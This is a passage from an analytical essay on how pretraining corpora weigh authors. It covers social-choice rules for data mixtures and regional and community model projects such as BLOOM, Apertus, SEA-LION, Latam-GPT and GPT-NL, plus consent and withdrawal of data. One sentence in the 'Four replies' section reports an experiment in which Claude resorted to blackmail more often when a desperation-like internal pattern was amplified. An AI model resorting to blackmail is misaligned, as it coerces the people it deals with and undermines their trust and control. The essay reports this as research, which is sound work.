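Conitzer and colleagues focus on feedback after pretraining, and mention only in their closing lines that social choice could also help determine training data. Their starting point, everyone a system will affect, is still useful here. When it is impractical to ask everyone, they propose choosing a representative group, as citizens' assemblies do. Someone would need to speak for small children and animals. Conitzer and colleagues expect the result to be fairer, overlook less and win wider acceptance.

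This moves the question away from the authors. A retired bus driver who has never posted anything has no weight in the corpus under any of the five rules, but she could help choose the rule.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for every stage from the decision to build a system to its behaviour in use. Its model for data collection is portioning, a branch of social choice theory about dividing a fixed total. The organisers first sort possible training data into types, for example by source or medium. Stakeholders, who can include the whole public, then state the mixture they would like, and an aggregation rule combines their preferences into one set of shares that the developer can use as mixing weights. Stakeholders can also vote to exclude types of data they consider harmful. European data protection law mostly lets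 people make decisions about their own data, and this approach would also let them decide together which kinds of data a system may use.

The rule for combining votes also matters. Suppose three groups vote on the share of a corpus that should come from forums, and their honest answers are 60%, 60% and 30%. The average is 50%. If the third group says 0% instead, the average falls to 40%, which is closer to what it wants. The median stays at 60% either way, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating, as Conitzer and colleagues point out for raters' scores. But if one group wants only forums, another only newspapers and the third only books, the median share of every type is zero.

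Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity, which rules out giving some voters more weight than others, is the right standard for AI, since a system may affect some people far more than others. They also note that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone equally, as when its developer consults no outsiders.

Bachmann and colleagues' proposal is a framework that they have not tested. They leave open who the stakeholders are, and suggest that a democratic process should settle how much weight each group gets. Baum's objection applies here, because someone must decide who takes part in that process. His example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere depended first on a vote by men. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for volunteer curation, where somebody must still act as gatekeeper.

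A more practical worry is that stakeholders would be voting on what goes into the corpus without knowing how it will affect the model. In the experiments described earlier, removing harmful web pages made one model slightly less safe, and removing stories about AI made another behave better. Few people would have predicted both results. It may make more sense to ask the public how an assistant should answer contested questions, and to ask about the corpus only where people have a direct interest in it, such as whether it covers their language or uses their work.

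### Four replies

Many developers would say that pretraining needs no mandate because it gives a model knowledge, and they are partly right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that base models already have much of the competence that people credit to post-training, and a good share of that competence is knowledge. But the argument depends on a clean line between facts and values, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) questions. Its example is the sentence "powerful AIs are aligned", which looks like a fact a model could learn from its training text but might also affect how the model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* gives further reason to doubt the line, since changes to the corpus led to changes in behaviour. A librarian can buy more chemistry than poetry without a mandate, but library readers choose their own books,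 while an assistant blends its sources into one answer.

Another reply is that a corpus needs variety more than it needs fair proportions. *Polling Latent Opinions* (2022) proposes questioning a language model about the opinions in its training text, as a pollster questions a random sample. If a model can reproduce the opinions of the town's homeowners on request, it matters less that they wrote only a quarter of the posts. This is a good argument for including everybody, and for setting minimum amounts of text from small groups. But it does little for people who wrote nothing, and simulated groups have tended to show less variety than real ones. It also doesn't address which opinions a model gives by default, which matters because most people who ask an assistant for advice won't specify whose opinions they want.

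The third reply is that developers answer for the finished model, wherever its habits came from. Anthropic accepts something close to this in its published guidance for Claude, where it writes about shaping Claude's personality that "even inaction is a kind of action". By the same reasoning, a developer who keeps the weights the web gives each author has chosen those weights. This doesn't justify the weights, but it makes the developer responsible for justifying them, and outsiders can hardly hold a company to account for a corpus it keeps secret. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) asks for documentation instead of political balance, on the grounds that neutrality may be impossible. Xu and colleagues go further and want laws that require independent audits of how developers curate their data.

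The most ambitious reply is that learning from human writing helps make models safe. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that language is full of norms. For example, making a promise commits the speaker, and making an excuse acknowledges a standard. A model must learn these relations to predict text well, so it already has a rough sense of help and harm when post-training begins. Older arguments about AI risk often involved a machine that pursued an arbitrary goal and was indifferent to such norms.

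As evidence, the essay cites a comparison of base and tuned models on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with repeated rounds, where people reward and retaliate, the base models predicted behaviour better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. This shows that they learned how people act, as pretraining is meant to teach them, but it is weaker evidence that they are inclined to act well. The essay raises this objection, using the example of an actor who can play both a saint and a villain, and concedes that models "inherit all of us". It describes an experiment in which Anthropic strengthened a pattern inside Claude that corresponds to desperation, and Claude resorted to blackmail more often. Anthropic traced such patterns largely to pretraining.

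Even if the essay is right, it gives little guidance on how much weight each author should get. If nearly every author treats a promise as binding, a model will learn that under any of the five weightings, because a weighted average leaves unanimous opinions unchanged. The weights matter where authors disagree, for instance about what a daughter owes her parents. The essay's argument is weakest there, though it does support keeping the record broad.

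### One principal, many interpreters

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the standard method of alignment as encoding the preferences that "a human" demonstrates into a reward function, which fits the single-principal framing. It also criticizes the field for rarely defining values at all. Kevin Baum (not the Baum quoted above) and Slavkovik find in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly. If pretraining is another hidden aggregation, the single-principal framing might seem simply false.

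Whether there is a right way to weight the authors depends on what the aggregation framing claims. The framing still holds as a view about whom a system should serve. A human translator learned her languages from thousands of people, but she works for the client who hired her.

The framing doesn't fully describe where behaviour comes from. Suppose a manager asks a model for a fair reference for an employee who was often late. "Fair" could mean mentioning the lateness or leaving it out. The manager hasn't said which, so the model relies on how other people have used the word, as reweighted by post-training. The same happens when a developer tries to fill such gaps. Anthropic tells Claude to default to the response a thoughtful senior Anthropic employee would think best, given the goals of the user and of the business deploying it. But Claude's idea of what a thoughtful person would think comes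 partly from text by people who have never worked at Anthropic.

The hidden aggregation therefore supplies an interpretation of the principal's wishes rather than adding millions of principals, and its influence grows with how much the principal leaves unsaid. A principal who notices the interpretation can correct it, as the manager can by asking for the lateness to be included. Correcting it is harder for someone who shares the assumptions in the corpus or never sees the alternative.

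This seems harmless for one manager. But if a million managers ask for fair references and accept the same reading of "fair", the model has in effect set a convention for a large part of the job market. Each manager got roughly what they wanted, but the employees had no say. The single-principal framing misses this effect because it covers only one relationship at a time. The case for collective control is also strongest here, since most of the people affected are neither the principals nor the authors.

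## Can a corpus be built around a different set of authors?

The five weightings in the bypass example only change how much weight to give people whose writing a crawler had already found. Another option is to collect text from other people, which several governments have paid researchers to do for a country or region. A few communities collect text or recordings in their own language and decide who may use them.

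### Letting volunteers pick the sources

BigScience began in May 2021 as a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, who wanted to train an open model about the size of GPT-3 on more representative text. They trained the model, BLOOM, on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM's corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

BigScience participants chose languages partly based on who had joined the project, because they wanted people who knew each language to choose its sources. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes hackathons with local groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. People added sources for their own languages to a shared catalogue, which grew to 252 entries, with at least 21 for each category of language. Participants also proposed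 456 websites to widen the geographical spread of the English, Spanish and Chinese text. Sources that people selected and documented in this way make up 62% of the corpus.

The other 38% came from a web crawl, which the researchers used because they were about a third short of the text they needed to make good use of their computing time and because they wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models. Native speakers still set the filter thresholds for 13 languages. The filters removed 49% of the Bengali documents, 17% of the English and 5% of the Basque.

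Choosing the sources for ROOTS was different from choosing how much text each language contributed. English makes up 30% of the corpus, followed by Chinese at 16%, French at 13% and Spanish at 11%. All the African languages together come to 0.4 gigabytes, or about 0.03% of the text in human languages. They had many entries in the catalogue, but those entries yielded very little text.

Routine cleaning also removed small sources. The team extracted text from 539 of the websites and ended up with 147, partly because it dropped any site with less than two megabytes of text left. A bug limited the GitHub code to projects under one family of licences, which excluded programmers who used only other licences.

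### Switzerland's model and the world's web

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a set of language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. English made up about 56% of the tokens available for the first stage of pretraining.

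Nearly all the non-English text comes from FineWeb-2, a public collection of filtered web pages. Apertus therefore represents many more languages than most models do, but the developers kept these languages in the proportions in which they occur on the web. They applied quality filters only to the 20 largest languages, because the rest had too little text to discard any. In an appendix, the developers also list possible Swiss sources, which they say pretraining does not currently use.

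The model's Swiss character comes mostly from post-training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. They then asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited online and through a university laboratory, whether chatbots should follow each article. Among people who took a side, an average of 97% said yes. But the articles cover goals such as giving accurate answers, preventing harm and keeping humans in control, which few people anywhere would oppose. The survey had no comparison group abroad, so it can't show whether the charter is distinctively Swiss.

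The developers applied the charter to controversial questions by having Alibaba's Qwen3-32B score possible answers against it. For other subjects, they used a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. If reward models inherit leanings from the language models they are built on, as Christian and colleagues found, then foreign companies' models, and through them their pretraining authors, also influenced how the Swiss charter was applied to Apertus.

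Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, got 46,923 tuning examples in its six written varieties. The examples are dictionary entries, translated sentences and exercises in telling the varieties apart. They should help the model use Romansh, but they contain little of what Romansh speakers chose to write about.

The developers released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, and the canton of Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Early users were critical, and some called it unusable. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

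### Regional text on top of someone else's model

Pretraining a large model is expensive, so many regional projects take an existing model and continue pretraining it on local text. Feng and colleagues did the same with partisan news. The original authors still influence the resulting model, with the new authors' text added at the end of training.

AI Singapore, a national research programme, has done this for Southeast Asian languages since 2023 under the name SEA-LION. One earlier version started from Google's Gemma and added about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, including English and Chinese, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). The latest, from September 2026, starts from two of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. It adds 150 billion tokens of text for the smaller model and 33.5 billion for the larger, according to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026).

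That text contains little ordinary writing, such as newspaper columns from Jakarta or blog posts from Hanoi. The developers chose question-and-answer data, step-by-step reasoning, code and sentences paired with their English translations, and gave the most weight to instruction data in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese.

The people who wrote NVIDIA's training text, by contrast, contribute to SEA-LION at three stages. Their text trained the starting model. During post-training, SEA-LION learned to match the probabilities given by a larger NVIDIA model. The developers then merged the result with NVIDIA's own tuned models.

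Latam-GPT follows the same plan with more local writing. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project and launched the model in Santiago on 10 February 2026. Exame's *Nheengatu ou Bororo* (2026) reports that the model has 70 billion parameters and starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and that the project obtained its text under explicit licences. CNN Chile's *Microsoft se suma a Latam GPT* reports more than 300 billion tokens of training text in Spanish and Portuguese, and about 60 participating institutions in 15 countries. The sources include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*.

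The project's promoters say that Spanish makes up about 4% of the data used to train large models and Portuguese about 2%. Meta says it trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens. If the promoters' shares held for Llama, the new text would raise the two languages' combined share of its training data from 6% to about 8%. The effect on the model may be larger than that increase suggests, since text added at the end of training sometimes changes a model more than the same amount spread throughout.

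Development cost only $550,000, and most of the money came from a regional development bank and CENIA itself, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. In late October 2026, Microsoft promised another $250,000 in cloud credits. A second version will add Quechua and one of two Indigenous languages of Brazil, Nheengatu or Bororo.

### Permission and translation

The Dutch project GPT-NL uses only text its developers have permission to use. Three public bodies are building it: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative for universities. TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) announced that the Ministry of Economic Affairs had funded the start of the project. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* gives the public budget as €13.5 million.

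News publishers, the most important suppliers, are contributing 25 years of newspaper text, which TNO expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025). The national library has sat on the project's content board since 2024 and supplies out-of-copyright Dutch heritage texts, according to CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026). Slides from GPT-NL (2026) give a total of about 540 billion tokens, which the model trains on three times. Five organisations began testing a beta version in late February 2026, and the developers planned a wider release for the second half of the year.

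India's public corpora deal with the shortage of text partly by translating. The best known come from AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whose Sangraha collection covers 22 Indian languages. It combines web pages and scanned documents with Wikimedia articles that software translated from English. The government's Bhashini programme also asks the public to donate recordings and translations. A translated Tamil article can teach a model Tamil vocabulary, but it doesn't add Tamil speakers as authors, because an English Wikipedia editor probably decided what the article covers.

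| Project | Starting point | Text | Who chose it | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | None | 1.6 terabytes | Volunteers for 62%, a web crawl for the rest | Finished in 2022 |
| Apertus | None | 15 trillion tokens | Mostly a web crawl, with developers' filters | Version 1.5 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | 150 or 33.5 billion tokens added | AI Singapore | Released September 2026 |
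| Latam-GPT | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Over 300 billion tokens added | CENIA and partner institutions | Second version in preparation |
| GPT-NL | None | About 540 billion tokens | Developers and whoever gave permission | Pilots during 2026 |

### Communities that keep the data

In the national projects, writers hand over their text, or somebody else does it for them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, instead holds decades of recordings of Māori speakers itself and has built speech recognition for the language. In 2018, volunteers recorded about 300 hours of speech for the broadcaster in ten days.

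Te Hiku shares material under its own Kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* roughly means guardianship, and under the licence Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they come from instead of claiming to own them. Anyone who wants to use them has to ask, and the benefits are supposed to go back to Māori. An ordinary open-source licence lets everybody use material on equal terms. Te Hiku objects that equal terms mostly favour companies with the money and computers to take advantage of them.

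The CARE principles state a similar idea in general form. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019, and they cover collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The earlier FAIR principles ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds that Indigenous peoples should decide how others use data about them, even if the data is easy to find. The CARE principles have no legal force of their own, so they need a licence, contract or law to back them up.

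Masakhane is a different kind of community project, whose members work on their own languages and make datasets that aren't available elsewhere. One is MasakhaNER, a collection of news sentences in ten African languages in which speakers labelled the names of people and places. Speakers have a say in what researchers build, but they have much less control afterwards because members generally publish what they make. These datasets are also far too small to pretrain a language model.

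These projects are relevant to pretraining mainly as examples of how to govern data. Te Hiku's archive is mostly speech, and no widely used chatbot was trained mainly on a corpus that a community governs.

### From consent to withdrawal

Suppose the speakers of the small language in the earlier example decide to let a developer use their folk tales.

Someone must have the right to approve the use of the tales. Under copyright law, that may be the linguist who wrote them down, or nobody if they are old enough. Under CARE, the speakers would decide as a group, so they would need a council or similar body to represent them, and a way for a family to object if it considers a tale private.

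The council next has to agree terms with the developer. It might allow a translation tool but not a general chatbot, forbid the developer to pass the text on, and ask for free use of the finished tool. It should also say what happens if another company builds a new model on the developer's. A standard Creative Commons licence would save a lot of negotiation, but the council could not later revoke it from anyone who followed its terms.

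Access control makes the terms easier to enforce. The most open method is a public download. BigScience requires users to commit to an ethical charter before they can access a large part of ROOTS. The strictest method is to keep the tales on the council's own computers and run the training there. A developer can then train a small add-on module on the tales without changing the main model, and the council can hold the only copy of the module.

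None of this helps if a school has already posted the tales on its website, where a crawler can find them. A developer that uses them without asking hasn't agreed to the terms, and the council may not find out, since most companies don't disclose their corpora.

Withdrawal is simple before training starts. The council asks the developer to delete its copy, and the developer can check whether it has done so. Afterwards, the tales have made tiny changes to billions of parameters, which no one can reverse one by one, and "withdrawal" can mean several things:

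| What the developer does | What it achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the text and leaves it out of the next version | New models don't learn from it | The present model is unchanged |
| Blocks answers that repeat the tales | Users can't read them through the chatbot | Their influence on other answers |
| Trains the model to make the tales less likely ("unlearning") | The model seldom reproduces them | Possibly a hidden trace, which later tuning may bring back |
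| Deletes the add-on module, if it used one | Removes the influence completely | Nothing, provided the main model never saw the tales |
| Retrains without the tales | Removes the influence completely from the new model | Copies of the old model that other people hold |

Retraining is slow even for a modest model. According to GPT-NL's slides, one pass through the text takes about a month and a half on 88 specialised chips. Three passes would take more than four months, so the developers could hardly retrain the model each time a newspaper changed its mind about contributing text.

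Many agreements therefore aim only to stop the model from repeating its training text. TNO says that its contracts with publishers include strict measures to prevent anyone from extracting articles, and that publishers will be paid when the model comes out. The Apertus developers left a small share of tokens out of the training objective so that the model couldn't memorize long passages, and found that it didn't recite text even after seeing it 128 times. Preventing repetition protects a newspaper's sales but does less for a community that objects to outsiders using its stories at all, because the model still learns from them.

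Apertus is also the best example of withdrawal on the scale of the web. Its developers collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of up to a million English and a million non-English domains. If a site's file barred AI crawlers, they removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This cut about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English ones. Sites without a robots.txt file stayed in. The first version did not reflect later opt-outs, and individual writers on a large platform could not opt out on their own.

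Respecting licences can also make a model less capable. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed tuning examples with unsuitable licences, the average score fell by 5.8% on one set of tests and by 4.3% on a multilingual set.

Open models are the hardest to recall. Swissinfo reports more than a hundred derivatives of Apertus, including one from the SEA-LION project. If an author withdrew her text now, the Swiss developers could honour the request in version 2.0, but they could not recall every copy of version 1.

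### Different values, or better Burmese?

Nearly all the tests of these models measure language and knowledge. The SEA-LION developers provide the best comparison, because they tested their model and the NVIDIA model it came from on the same tasks. The larger model's overall score rose from 49.3 to 63.4 on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in seven Southeast Asian languages on which random guessing scores zero. The scores in its "cultural" category also rose in every language:

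| Language | NVIDIA's model | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 37.7 |
| Tamil | 18.8 | 47.5 |
| Vietnamese | 35.5 | 50.8 |
| Malay | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| Indonesian | 48.8 | 67.9 |
| Thai | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| Filipino | 53.1 | 71.7 |

The smaller model did less well. In Thai and Vietnamese it scored below the newer of the two NVIDIA models of the same size.

Most of the cultural questions test knowledge of how things in a culture relate to each other. The Filipino score also includes KALAHI, a test designed with native speakers in the Philippines, which checks whether a model responds appropriately to situations Filipinos might plausibly meet. An invented example would be how to turn down a second helping from a friend's grandmother. This comes closer to testing values, since a model could know the custom and still advise something blunter.

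Yet the Filipino gain can't be credited to Filipino authors in the pretraining text, because the developers say they included no dedicated Filipino data when they continued the model's pretraining. The improvement must come from post-training, which did include Filipino examples, or from what the model learned in other languages.

Evidence on Latin America is also about knowledge. CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, said in La Nación's *Inteligencia artificial* that leading models make things up 20% to 40% more often about Latin America and the Caribbean than about the global North. The blogger vgaraujov, in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, compared Latam-GPT with Meta's tuned version of the same Llama model and two newer, smaller models, and found that the regional training improved answers to questions about Latin America. But a model can learn more facts about Peru without its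 advice on matters such as marriage reflecting Peruvian values any better.

The few comparisons of values, such as the survey tests of AceGPT-Chat and Bielik described earlier, are weak or discouraging. They also involve tuned models, so they can't show how the different text affected the base models.

A direct test would take fairly little work, because SEA-LION's developers released the larger model both before and after post-training. A researcher could ask NVIDIA's base model and SEA-LION's the same value questions in Indonesian, Burmese and English, with the answer options in every order, and then have both write open-ended advice. If the two gave the same answers in each language, the added text would have changed the model's fluency but not its values. Researchers could run the same test on Latam-GPT and Llama, but only if CENIA released Latam-GPT as it was before tuning.

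### Are these models really different?

Marcio Aguiar, who leads NVIDIA's business in Latin America, told La Nación that the region should concentrate on using existing tools and developing products for its own culture, instead of doing everything from scratch. Latam-GPT partly follows this approach by starting from Llama, which its critics think undermines the project. NPLA's *Lohnt sich der Traum von einer lateinamerikanischen KI?* (2026) points to the project's dependence on Amazon and Meta. Eugenio Herrera-Berg, an engineer at CENIA, admits the contradiction but says such alliances made sense when CENIA had little computing power.

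For values, the important dependence is on Meta's pretraining text. Its authors' habits still shape the model, and presumably determine the answer wherever the Latin American text offers nothing relevant. A regional developer could reply that this is a good tradeoff, because photosynthesis doesn't need a separate Chilean account and 300 billion tokens could be enough to shift answers on subjects where Latin Americans do differ. Far less text was enough in the experiments with documents about well-behaved AI, but those documents all pushed in the same direction, while court decisions and textbooks don't.

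A developer who starts from another company's model also gets its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. NVIDIA's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. The SEA-LION developers think this limits what the model can learn from more text in these languages. It also makes the model slower for people who use it in these languages, and more expensive when a service charges by the token.

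Another objection is that regional corpora replace foreign elites with local ones. Judges wrote the court decisions from Buenos Aires, and officials usually approve school textbooks. GPT-NL's newspapers contain the views of journalists and the people they quote, and its heritage texts contain those of Dutch people who died long ago. A market trader in Lima may have no more weight in the text Latam-GPT added than in Llama's original training text.

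This seems right, because licensed text is easiest to get from institutions, which own archives and can sign contracts, while ordinary people's messages are scattered and often private. Still, a Colombian textbook reflects assumptions that an American one doesn't. Projects can also reach other people by recording speech, as Te Hiku and Bhashini do. CENIA gathers data for the model through its chatbot, Copuchat, though its users are presumably people already interested in AI.

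State involvement is more worrying when a government funds the model, supplies the documents and helps run the project. The Dutch Interior Ministry now leads GPT-NL's next phase, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). The Netherlands has a free press, and GPT-NL's developers work at some distance from ministers, but a government that jails journalists could use the same arrangement to make its own account of a protest the only one in the corpus.

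A web crawl doesn't avoid this problem, because state media already supply a large share of the pages in languages such as Uyghur. A corpus hand-picked by exiles or independent scholars could reduce the state's share in such languages. Publishing the corpus also helps, since outsiders can then look for what is missing. Hernández-Cano and colleagues released the scripts that rebuild Apertus's training data, which is far more than most private companies offer. It is less clear how open Latam-GPT will be in practice. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) notes that the agreement with Microsoft doesn't specify the terms on which others may modify or reuse the model.

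The last difficulty is that speakers of small languages have to find sources, check filters, label sentences and sit on councils, often unpaid, while English speakers got capable models without organising anything. If they publish the result, large companies can use it for free, but if they restrict it, the large models may stay bad at their language. Durán accepts that companies will use the work for free. He told La Nación that he hopes Latam-GPT won't last long, because CENIA is releasing its data and tests so that other developers can improve their own models.

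Te Hiku's licence is an attempt to get something in return for the work, and GPT-NL pays publishers for theirs. Both arrangements depend on having something that a developer needs and can't get elsewhere. A national newspaper archive meets that condition. For most developers, 2,000 speakers and a book of folk tales won't, so those speakers may have the right to refuse but very little power to bargain.
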